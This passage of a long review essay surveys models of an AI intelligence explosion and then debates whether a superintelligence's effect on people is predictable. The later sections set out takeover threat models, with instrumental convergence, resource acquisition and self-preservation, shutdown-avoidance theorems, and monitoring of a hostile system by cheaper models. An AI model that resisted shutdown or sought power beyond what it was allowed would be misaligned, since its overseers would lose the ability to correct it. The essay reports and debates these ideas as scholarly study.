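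A 30-fold speed-up would still fit two and a half years of progress into a month, but it could not last. Once research effort stops growing, a β of about 1 means that the growth rate halves each time software quality doubles, so five doublings would cancel the speed-up.

The case where ρ is zero lies in between: more labour always helps, but each increase helps less than proportionally. Ho and Whitfill apply this case to their own estimates. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort and stays fixed, only the remaining third grows with the AI workforce, so they divide every estimate of r by three. That brings all the central values below 1. An explosion would then need an uncorrected r above 3, which is near the top of even the language-model interval.

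The best attempt to measure ρ is Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected data on labour and research computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and fitted two versions of the formula. The answer depends on how large useful experiments must be. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

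More efficient algorithms do not remove this obstacle by themselves. Suppose testing an idea properly requires an experiment one-hundredth the size of the leading model's training run. An algorithm that makes all training twice as efficient halves the computation this experiment needs, but developers can also use it to make the leading model correspondingly more powerful. The next idea then needs an experiment one-hundredth the size of the new model's training run, which takes up the same share of the chips as before.

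Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in this way. Results from small models can already predict some properties of much larger ones, and better research might extend the range of these predictions. But an idea that works at a small scale can fail at a large one, and then only an expensive test reveals the failure. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly assigned amounts of computing power and comparing how much they discover. This would address the question far more directly than any historical data, but testing ideas at the largest scale would require the chips for a full-sized training run.

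### Data, stubborn tasks and long training runs

AI systems have learned mostly from internet text and from demonstrations by human experts. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current rate of progress. Demonstrations also become less useful once an AI system is better at the task than the people demonstrating it.

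Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that the feedback loop doesn't need ever more data, because better software by definition gets the same ability from less data and computing power. The loop does need better data, which AI systems would have to produce themselves once they pass the human level. Forethought expects this to slow an explosion but not prevent it.

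AI systems can learn from their own attempts most easily where a computer can check the answer. A system can try many solutions to a programming problem, run them, and learn from those that work. Much of AI research is like this, since an AI system can change a training method and measure the result. Biology is different because cell cultures grow no faster when an AI runs the experiment. An intelligence explosion might therefore produce superb AI researchers well before it produced superb biologists.

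Even within AI research, people disagree about how far this method can go. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Davidson of Forethought, one of Chan's co-authors, expects companies to solve the problem with money: "The market economy will find a way." Tom Reed, formerly of the Centre for the Governance of AI, replies that research consists of many separate skills, such as designing experiments and coordinating dozens of projects, and that each takes real experience to learn. The growth equation starts from full automation, and Reed's point concerns the step before it. If he is right, the loop would start later, whatever the value of r.

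Tasks that are hard to automate cause a similar difficulty. If AI systems do 90% of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research becomes only ten times faster. At 99%, it becomes a hundred times faster. The remaining tasks therefore limit the speed-up far more than their share of the work suggests, and a company whose AI systems write over 80% of its code may still be a long way from a tenfold speed-up.

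Tasks that have not been automated can hold back the rest of the research, but this limit changes as automation spreads. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Davidson and three economists in which both software and hardware research contain such tasks, yet fast enough automation in both fields can still set off an explosion. The model shows only that an explosion is possible in principle, because nobody has measured which tasks would remain or how strongly they would hold back the rest.

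Finally, some research takes time. A leading company's training run can last three months or more. Companies can avoid part of this wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, or by finding methods that reach the same ability with less training. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much time either approach could save.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

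The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, thinks that believers in an intelligence explosion have not justified their growth assumptions. He grants that AI may reach roughly human intelligence, but doubts that it would then keep accelerating until machines were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He criticizes, for example, a 2014 model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9, and becomes infinite at 18.

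Thorstad starts from the premise that a claim as extraordinary as an intelligence explosion needs extraordinary evidence. He then argues that good ideas get harder to find, that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, that growth runs into physical limits, and that intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He uses these arguments to place the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion, not to prove that one is impossible.

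His evidence on ideas comes from research on drugs and computer chips. A billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, led to over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and to fewer than one in the 2000s. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, so the industry had to spend far more to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, the pace known as Moore's law.

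The growth equation already includes diminishing returns, through the exponent β, and they prevent acceleration only if they are strong enough to bring r below 1. Thorstad's own figures for chips give an r of about 5, because research input rose eighteen-fold, or about four doublings, while 43 years of Moore's law amounts to more than twenty. This overstates the returns to labour alone, since the spending also bought equipment. Still, an industry's research productivity can fall severely while its r is far above 1.

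Thorstad is right that one slow component limits the whole process. In his example, nine-tenths of a process is accelerated and the rest is unchanged, which allows at most a tenfold speed-up. That limit would defeat Bostrom's model, but Chan and colleagues' 17-month calculation also stops at a tenfold speed-up. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much growth counts as an "explosion".

*Rebooting the singularity* uses this gap as a defence. It separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argues that the weak version has much better support and is almost as worrying for AI safety. This seems the right reply to Thorstad, but anyone who defends only a period of very fast progress can no longer assume that it would end with machines as far beyond us as we are beyond mice.

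Thorstad's argument about intelligence depends on the choice of scale. He cites research showing that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. But chess ratings use the logarithmic Elo scale, on which each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. Ord points out that the same progress in chess is exponential when measured by those odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence.

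This reply does not justify the assumption that E is proportional to A, and Thorstad's challenge to that assumption is stronger. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022. Thorstad asks in what sense computers became 33 million times more intelligent, and why intelligence in that sense should bring a proportional gain in the ability to design AI. The question has to be answered for a model in which systems get smarter, but not for one in which copies only get cheaper to run, since twice as many copies are twice as many workers.

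Thorstad makes a related objection to David Chalmers, who defended the idea that more intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's evidence was that Alan Turing, whose abilities he thought only a little greater than an average person's, helped create the computer. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of the field, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement.

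The estimates of r draw on far more data than that, but they have the same weakness. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, progress becomes ten times faster only if software quality improves about 370-fold while r stays at its present value. Thorstad published his paper in May 2024, before AI systems wrote most of the code at the companies that build them. That change makes it much more plausible that the loop would start, but it has little bearing on whether r would stay as high over such a large improvement.

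### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

Wherever ε is positive, the growth equation has a singularity. Ord shows that this is largely a product of the equation's form. (He writes r for the exponent 1 + ε. With Chan and colleagues' numbers his r would be 1.39 and theirs 1.386, but the two nearly coincide only because β happens to be close to 1.)

A quantity reaches infinity at a finite date if the times it needs for each small step upwards add up to a finite total. If dA/dt = f(A), that total is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity. The integral is finite for f(A) = A^(1+ε) with any positive ε, but infinite for f(A) = A·log A, even though the growth rate keeps rising. In the second case, the solution is A₀ raised to the power e^t. With a starting value of 2 and time in years, A is about 7 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. It eventually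 outpaces any exponential but remains finite at every date.

Such an equation could arise if each AI researcher's output rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learned a little from each other's work. Ord admits that this needs a rather special balance of forces, which any strong tendency for ideas to get harder to find would upset. This exception would matter little on its own, but there are others.

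Growth usually stays finite over any given period once the model includes the time each round of the loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time. In the growth equation the loop is continuous, so every tiny improvement feeds back at once. Real AI systems have to be designed, trained and put to work before they can help build the next one. If every round takes at least a month, at most twelve fit in a year. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so the total after a year is also finite.

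A singularity therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough to fit infinitely many rounds into a finite time. Ord proves that a singularity occurs exactly when this condition holds and the gains add up without limit. The size of the gains therefore matters much less than how fast the rounds get shorter. If the nth round takes 1/n years, there is no singularity, even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. If it takes 1/n^1.01 years, there is one, even if the nth round adds only 1/n to A.

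Ord illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, published in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and AI researchers running on the new computers then work twice as fast. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so computing speed becomes infinite after four years. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because chips take time to make. The doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, then one month each. Computing speed never becomes infinite, but from just before the end of the fourth year it grows about 4,000-fold a year.

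Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a software version of the feedback loop, in which AI systems keep shortening the time it takes to train their successors. Ord thinks this training time would also reach a minimum. Rewriting the code that surrounds a model and gives it access to tools can take seconds, but Ord expects such small improvements to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Better methods for the initial training take months, and a successor to today's chip-making machines might take decades.

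From this, Ord derives a likely course for an explosion. Progress is exponential while people do the research. As AI systems take over, the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate, provided that each round still multiplies software quality by about the same factor. Eventually growth levels off as the systems approach some ceiling on capability. On this view, the growth equation fits the period of climbing growth rates, but it omits the limit on speed that ends this period before any limit on capability does.

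A rising growth rate alone doesn't imply a singularity. Suppose an AI system's capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the monthly rate kept rising by 10 percentage points, capability would follow roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would never become infinite. A modeller who assumed a power law would instead infer from the same three months that capability would become infinite.

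Some measures can become infinite without implying infinite capability. Engineers rate a machine by the average time between its failures, which becomes infinite if the machine stops failing. On a scale from 0 to 100% reliable, the same machine has only reached 100%. Ord compares this to black holes, whose early mathematical description contained a singularity at the outer boundary that later turned out to come from the choice of coordinates. A singularity in a measure of AI capability might likewise mean only that the systems had become perfect at one kind of task.

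### A fixed delay

Li and colleagues reach a similar result by changing the growth equation itself. In their version, an improvement takes a time D to reach the automated workforce, so the labour available today depends on how good the software was at time t − D:

dA/dt = c·A(t)^(1−β)·(k·A(t−D))^λ.

A fixed delay of any length removes the singularity for every value of r. With a three-month delay, systems that are already finished do all the research of the next three months. Their quality is finite, so the progress they can make in that time is also finite. The same holds for every later three-month period.

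Growth is still faster than exponential when r is above 1. In the long run, log A grows by a factor of r over each delay. With a three-month delay and an r of 1.386, it doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that had become a thousand times as good as at the start would be about a million times as good 6.4 months later, and a trillion times as good 6.4 months after that. Other limits would surely intervene well before then, so the absence of a singularity is not very reassuring in itself.

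The delay matters more in practice early on. Suppose software quality doubles every 4.5 months until full automation, and each improvement then takes three months to reach the workforce. With Chan and colleagues' λ and β, the delayed equation gives a tenfold speed-up after roughly three years, rather than the 17 months it would take without the delay. The three-month lag is shorter than today's doubling time but much longer than the later doublings, which would otherwise take two weeks.

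The theorem applies only if AI systems have to wait before using each improvement. If they could use some immediately, for instance by rewriting their own tools, whether the singularity returned would depend on how much progress these quick changes could sustain on their own. Ord guesses they could sustain very little.

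## Where capability would level off

With fixed exponents, the growth equation sets no upper limit on software quality. Even if r is below 1, quality keeps rising, though more and more slowly, and a delay in the loop doesn't change that. For quality to reach a limit, r has to fall as software improves.

Software progress on a given set of chips must eventually level off. The chips can store only finitely many programs, so there is a limit to how well any program they run can do a particular job. Once the software can't be improved any further, r, the return on research effort, is 0. If an explosion begins with r above 1, r must therefore fall below 1 at some point, and after that each doubling takes longer than the one before.

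Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives one reason for diminishing returns: researchers can find each idea only once. For example, they have already removed duplicated text from web training data and corrected the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from, so they cannot make either gain again.

### From acceleration to an S-curve

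Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, build a ceiling into the feedback loop. In their model, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software quality and reaches 0 at the ceiling. Each doubling takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before, where p does the job that λ does in the growth equation. Their central values at full automation are an r of 1.2 and a p of 0.3, with the ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so this is about 36 doublings.

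| Doublings completed | r | Length of the next doubling (first = 1) | Total time so far (first doubling = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 6 |
| 18 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 18 |
| 27 | 0.3 | 16 | 57 |
| 30 | 0.2 | 92 | 146 |
| 33 | 0.1 | 2,300 | 1,046 |

With these numbers, progress accelerates for six doublings and peaks at 14% above its starting speed. The model has a separate jump in speed at full automation. On a linear scale, the curve gets steeper for much longer, because each doubling adds twice as much as the last. It starts to flatten, forming an S, after about 30 doublings, when each doubling begins to take more than twice as long as the one before.

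Even in a model with a definite ceiling, progress can become negligible well below it. With the central values, the first doubling takes about 11 days, so the 34th would take around 70 years, and software would still be at an eighth of its ceiling when that doubling began.

The point at which acceleration ends is very sensitive to the starting value of r. Tadepalli estimates r for efficiency improvements at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. If r started at 1.07 and fell as Davidson and Houlden assume, acceleration would end once software was five times as good. It would end after a 64-fold improvement if r started at 1.2, and after a nearly 70-million-fold improvement if r started at 3.6, the top of their range.

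The straight-line fall in r is a guess, and Davidson and Houlden say it could be "very wrong in either direction". Returns might collapse early because the remaining improvements need enormous experiments. They might also hold up until software is within a factor of ten of the ceiling, in which case progress would accelerate most of the way there. Ord adds that growth can slow because a system nears some kind of perfection and has little room left to improve, or because its own size and complexity hold it back, in which case it could level off far from optimal.

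### Room for better software

Researchers at Forethought measure the distance to these limits in effective compute, which counts better software as extra chips. If a software improvement lets the same chips do work that would have taken ten times as many before, effective compute has risen by one order of magnitude.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that software has room to improve by about 12 orders of magnitude. The figure comes from their research note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which they call rough and which gives about 13. Both estimates start from the human brain. If the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, then 30 years of learning, or roughly 10^9 seconds, takes 10^24 operations. They guessed in early 2025 that training GPT-6 would take 10^29 operations. If each of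 those operations is as useful as one of the brain's, GPT-6 would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, which leaves room for at least five orders of magnitude of improvement.

The rest of the estimate concerns how far the brain is from the best possible learner, for which there is much less evidence. The research note allows another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, and the midpoint of 8 brings the total to 13. The later paper allows 7 for the same gap.

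Davidson and Houlden first assume a training run of 10^28 operations, which puts AI four orders of magnitude behind human learning. They widen that gap to between two and six orders of magnitude because both the training run and the brain's computation are uncertain. They then list ways to improve on human learning and guess how large a gain each might bring.

| Improvement on human learning | Guessed gain in efficiency |
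|---|---|
| Enough data for a network the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of the data relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining whatever makes some people cleverer than others | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
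| Copies that share information directly instead of in words | 3 to 10 times |

The low guesses multiply to about 7,000 and the high ones to about 90 trillion, or roughly 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the top of the range to 10 orders of magnitude because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning would give software 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of room to improve.

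The largest item comes from an analogy between the brain and language models. The brain has about 10^14 synapses (connections between nerve cells), but if it takes in one piece of data a second, it receives only 10^9 in 30 years. Language models do best with about 20 pieces of data for each parameter (an adjustable number that stores part of what the model has learned). If synapses are like parameters, the brain has far too little data for its size, and a smaller network trained on more data could match it with four or five orders of magnitude less computation. But the best ratio of data to synapses may be completely different for a brain, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge. Without this item, the high guesses would total 9 orders of magnitude instead of 14.

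The comparison also leaves out evolution, which took hundreds of millions of years to produce a brain that learns this efficiently. The brain shows that such a learner is possible, but not how hard it will be to find another. The biggest gain in training efficiency that Davidson and Houlden found was about 100-fold over three years, for models at the level of GPT-2. Even the low end of their range is 10,000 times larger than that gain.

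A gain of 16 orders of magnitude, as Davidson and Houlden mean it, would let developers use the same 10^28 operations to get a system as capable as the original software would have produced with 10^44. It can't mean training the same system with 10^16 times less computation, because that would leave only 10^12 operations. A good laptop can perform that many in about a second, and nobody could train an expert AI system with so few. No one has run a computation anywhere near 10^44 operations, so any estimate of how capable such a system would be is also an extrapolation.

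### The energy cost of computation

Computing power is limited by energy as well as by software. An ordinary computer constantly throws information away. When an AND gate, one of the basic components of a chip, gives the output 0, its two inputs could have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, and nobody can tell from the output which they were. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least

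E = k_B · T · ln 2

of energy as heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule is enough to erase at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

Davidson and colleagues convert this into a limit on arithmetic. Combining two 8-bit numbers into one erases 8 bits, and they allow a couple more for intermediate steps. At about 10 bits per operation, and with the number of erasures per joule rounded down, the limit is 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. They estimate that current chips perform about 10^13 operations per joule, which leaves room for about six orders of magnitude of improvement.

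Existing technology would reach its limit much sooner. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate that CMOS, the type of circuit in nearly all of today's processors, can perform at most 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of processors at the time. That is only two orders of magnitude, and the other four would require a successor to CMOS. The limit is this low partly because storing a bit reliably probably takes 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum, and even a very simple 4-bit operation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors. Charging the wires between transistors also uses energy, often more than the transistors do.

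Landauer's limit applies only to computers that erase information. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes the only way around it, reversible computing, in which the inputs can always be reconstructed from the outputs. Ho and colleagues leave out reversible designs because these would require rebuilding processors from the ground up. If engineers ever made them practical, the limit on chips would be higher than six orders of magnitude.

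### Chips, power and sunlight

AI developers can also get more computing power by making more chips, as long as there is energy to run them. Davidson and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that AI used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and that this share could rise a hundredfold. They think solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together, these increases would multiply the energy available to AI by 300,000, which they round down to five orders of magnitude. Collecting all the light the Sun gives off would add another nine orders of magnitude.

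| What improves | Room for improvement (orders of magnitude) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 12 |
| Chip technology | 6 | 18 |
| Chip production, with energy captured on Earth | 5 | 23 |
| Chip production, with the Sun's whole output | 9 | 32 |

These figures describe what is physically possible if people put up no obstacles. The world uses roughly 20 trillion watts of power, and 3,000 times that is about a third of the sunlight that strikes the planet. Our galaxy has some 200 billion stars, so even the Sun's whole output isn't a final limit, but Ord points out that expansion beyond the solar system would be slow.

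Practical limits are much closer than fundamental ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect the largest training runs to grow about 10,000-fold before power and other constraints stop that growth, probably within a decade. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also warns that power, cooling, networking and data-centre construction could hold AI back well before fundamental limits do. Developers might then know how to build a more capable system but lack the infrastructure to run it.

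The factors in the table also act on very different timescales. Developers can train a new model in a few months, but producing a large stock of improved chips takes longer, and building new chip factories takes years. Capability could therefore level off more than once. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find plausible, a rapid software explosion slows after about three orders of magnitude, and progress picks up again later as AI improves chips and builds factories. Anyone forecasting the level at which capability stops rising would have to say which plateau they meant.

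### How close progress would get

Physical limits are a poor guide to where a technology will level off. Nothing can travel faster than light, but airliners have cruised at about 900 kilometres an hour since the 1960s, less than a millionth of that speed. Air resistance near the speed of sound and the price of fuel kept them from going faster, and an engineer in 1930 who knew only about the speed of light could not have predicted where the plateau would be.

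Feedback loops can also stop far from any limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, a photocopier released in 1959. It saved trips to the library for researchers, including those at Xerox who were working on the next photocopier, so it helped a little to improve its own successors. The loop stopped almost at once because each round added so little.

Something similar could happen to AI if researchers can't make up for a shortage of chips with more labour. Whitfill and Wu show that software alone could then drive an explosion only if new ideas got easier to find as software improved. If ideas did get easier to find, even a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion. Otherwise, progress would slow down however far away the ceiling was.

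Ord also lists limits that come from an explosion's starting point. Even the best possible neural network may fall far short of what another design could do with the same computation, and a system may lack the training data it needs to learn certain skills. An explosion might therefore stall because of weaknesses in the AI that began it, and two explosions could end at different levels if they started with different designs or data. In that respect, the final level of capability may not be like the temperature of the glass of water, which ends up the same whatever the shape of the ice cube.

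The range for software is also very wide. A ceiling 6 orders of magnitude away allows a million-fold improvement, and one 16 orders away allows 10 billion times more. The range looks narrower if ability rises by the same amount each time effective compute grows tenfold. Davidson and colleagues estimate that three orders of magnitude have recently produced one jump the size of GPT-3 to GPT-4, so the range would be about two to five such jumps. But this assumes that the past relation between compute and ability will hold far above the human level, where nobody has been able to test it.

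The estimates are much better evidence that human ability is not the ceiling. Signals in the brain travel slowly, the brain has to fit inside a skull, and people have to pass on what they know through language. These constraints are a good reason to think capability could exceed the human level, but they don't show how far beyond it an explosion would go.

### What a ceiling on computation leaves open

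It is hard to tell from a limit on effective compute what an AI system could do. Davidson and Houlden use a guess by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that a million-fold increase might yield a thousand times as many copies, each thinking four times faster and significantly more capable. Starting from 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts, that would mean 30 million AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden estimate that each would be ahead of the best human expert by about three times the gap between the best expert and a typical one. Even the bottom of the range for software would be enough for gains this large.

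Abilities that depend on more than computation would grow less. Ord notes that even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could lose a game if its opponent starts with a big enough advantage. In Nim, where players take turns removing counters from piles, even the cleverest player will lose from some starting positions to anyone who knows the winning rule.

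Chaotic systems also limit prediction. If small errors in measuring the atmosphere doubled every two days, measuring it a thousand times more accurately would extend a useful weather forecast by only about 20 days, and more computation can't replace the missing measurements. Ord also doubts that present methods would produce broad ability even with unlimited effective compute, because those methods work best where a computer can check the answers.

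Power could keep growing after intelligence levels off. Human brains have changed little in the last 10,000 years, but people have gone from stone tools to nuclear reactors by accumulating knowledge and building better equipment. AI systems whose software had stopped improving could do the same, starting with our knowledge and factories.

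## Whether the outcome for people can be predicted

Someone who knew exactly where capability would level off still wouldn't know what would happen to people. Systems with the same abilities could cure our diseases or cover our farmland with their own power plants. Yudkowsky nevertheless thinks the outcome is predictable, and his argument began with an observation about chess.

### A winner whose moves nobody can guess

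In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. For either man's next move, his guess would be whatever move looked best to Yudkowsky himself. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his forecast of the result, since it makes him think Kasparov is more likely to win.

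His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he is confident that they will arrive, and would be equally confident if they had started in another part of town. To be confident, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the roads.

One reader objected that a pinball always ends up in the hole at the bottom, yet nobody thinks gravity is intelligent. Another replied that we can work out that the ball will reach the bottom if we know how it tends to bounce at each point. But knowing how likely Kasparov is to make each chess move isn't enough to predict that he will win, the second reader argued, because we also need to know that he is trying to win.

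A third reader found nothing mysterious in this and compared it to a thermostat. If the thermostat is set to 20°C, the room will stay close to 20°C, although nobody can say when the heating will come on. The temperature is predictable because the heating responds to the weather, which also makes its timing unpredictable. In the glass of hot water, differences between paths shrink because heat flows from warm to cold. On the way to the airport, they shrink because the driver corrects for them, taking another route if a road is closed.

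Yudkowsky and Soares now use the chess program Stockfish 17 instead of Kasparov. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that smarter AI systems will be harder to predict in detail, but more certain to get where they are steering. A footnote explains how someone can be sure of the result without predicting the moves. The rules of chess determine what follows from every move, but nobody can see all the consequences. When a much stronger player makes a move that looks odd, we should conclude that we have missed something, not that the player is losing.

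### What makes the win predictable

A forecast of the outcome for people depends first on the AI's goal. If someone secretly set the chess engine Stockfish to lose as fast as possible, it would be just as good at steering the game, but anyone who predicted that it would win would be wrong.

How well the outcome can be predicted also depends on the size of the advantage. On the Elo scale used in chess, a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to take about 64% of the points, with a draw counting as half. That rises to 91% for a lead of 400 points and 99% for a lead of 800. Winning takes resources as well as skill, since even the chess engine Stockfish can't win with only a king.

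We know Stockfish's advantage from an enormous number of games, but we have no such record of contests between a superintelligence and humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the contest to resemble a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. Kraus (2025) is less sure in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of their book. Better security at AI companies and biology laboratories would give a hostile system fewer opportunities, and cheaper AI models could monitor its messages. There might also be billions of other capable AI agents with reasons to stop any single system from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to steer those agents either, and that the agents might cooperate with one another and leave us out.

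Steering a chaotic system takes much less foresight than forecasting it, so the difficulty of planning far ahead in a chaotic world may not protect us. In a discussion at Understanding AI, a newsletter, someone gave the example of fusion reactors. The hot plasma inside them is extremely chaotic and would disperse within milliseconds, but fairly simple control systems hold it in place because they react so fast. The reply was that Yudkowsky still tends to overstate what intelligence can do. We can't tell from either point how large an advantage an AI system would have over people trying to stop it.

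In chess, unlike most of life, one side's win is also always the other side's loss. Barnett raised this in the discussion of Duleba's strategy post, when asked why he didn't accept the Stockfish example. He asked why we should expect a zero-sum game, and why all of humanity would be on one side and all the AI systems on the other. He also asked what "winning" would mean, since it could mean that an AI system ends up with more resources than we have or that it kills everyone.

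In Yudkowsky's examples, Kasparov's win over Mr. G at chess and a driver's arrival at the destination are equally predictable. But Kasparov's success is bad for Mr. G, while the passenger wants the driver to succeed. To know which case a superintelligence would resemble, we have to know what outcome it is aiming for and whether people could go on living if it succeeded.

### Different goals, same means

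Yudkowsky and Soares expect that present training methods would give a superintelligence a great many strange goals that nobody could predict. The chess argument needs a known goal, so it can't support their forecast alone. They add a principle called instrumental convergence, which holds that very different goals call for many of the same means.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends both this principle and the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If so, high intelligence would not guarantee good intentions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* that Steve Omohundro had already argued that advanced AI systems of any design would by default have reasons to acquire computing power and other resources. Self-preservation is another standard example, because a system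 that no longer exists can do little to achieve its goals.

In *Instrumental Convergence*, another part of the book's online material, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to driving. Drivers have different destinations, but nearly all must stop for fuel. A superintelligence could likewise harm us without malice, because it would need the resources we live on. They admit that a superintelligence could care deeply about people. But if developers race to build systems that don't care about us, they expect a bad result that is "relatively insensitive to the details of the AI's steering target".

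The argument would work if nearly every goal led to the same result for people, because we could then predict that result without knowing the goal. So it matters which results the goals have in common. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes four hypothetical superintelligences. One maximises paperclips, one maximises diamonds, and one only wants to keep a button pressed for as long as possible. The fourth is working towards a flourishing civilisation of happy beings, spread across galaxies. All four would want to transport matter and energy efficiently.

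Because this list includes the happy civilisation, we can predict little about what happens to people from the shared means alone. We could predict that a superintelligence would transform a great deal of matter, but not whether anyone would enjoy the result. To predict the outcome for people, Yudkowsky and Soares need the further premise that only a small share of the goals we might get by accident are best served by keeping people alive and free.

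### How much power an AI would seek

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that defenders of instrumental convergence usually show much less than a catastrophe requires. Power might be useful for an agent's goals without the agent seeking it, and an agent might seek power without seeking enough to permanently disempower humanity. Most people want some money, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to take over the world. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

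This is a good objection to anyone who moves straight from "power is useful" to "AI will take power from us". It is less effective against Yudkowsky and Soares, because their argument is about systems that don't care about people. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because of values that such a system would lack. He replies that nobody has shown that developers will build systems with so little concern for us. For example, a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly a threat.

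Thorstad is optimistic because language models understand instructions much better than the systems in older thought experiments. In one of these, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an AI system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone on Earth tumours to test its drugs. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he considered far from the best available. It refused, on the grounds that the aim was to save lives and reduce suffering. This shows that the model could recognise what was wrong with the plan. A more powerful system might still not act on that knowledge, just as many people steal despite knowing why it is wrong.

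Yudkowsky and Soares make much the same point when they dismiss a chatbot's assurances that it is friendly, because its makers trained it to say such things. Barnett and colleagues reply that we could explain away anyone's good behaviour like this. A co-worker who brings homemade biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but we don't take the idea seriously without specific evidence. We judge co-workers from a lifetime's experience of other people, though, and the two sides disagree partly about how far that experience applies to AI.

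Other researchers have tried to settle the question mathematically. Thorstad examines a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which counts the ways an agent could value the states it can reach. Suppose an agent will end up in one of four states, one of which is being shut down. If it values all four differently, there are 24 ways to rank them, and 18 of those put a state other than shutdown first. So on "most" assignments of values, the agent would try to stay on.

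Thorstad replies with a thought experiment he calls Dreamland, in which the shutdown state is replaced with 97 harmless ones. In each, the agent stays for ever and counts sheep in a slightly different way. One of these states now ranks first in 97% of rankings. By the same reasoning, most agents would therefore shut themselves away and count sheep, and anyone worried about AI would only need to make these states available. A sensible agent would more likely regard all 97 states as much the same. But then the number of states is little help in predicting what the agent will do, and the original argument that agents would avoid shutdown fails too.

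### When unknown goals do point the same way

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in the principle. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, and assumes that an agent always chooses the option with the highest expected value according to its own goals. Under several versions of this definition, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to take the option that gives it more power.

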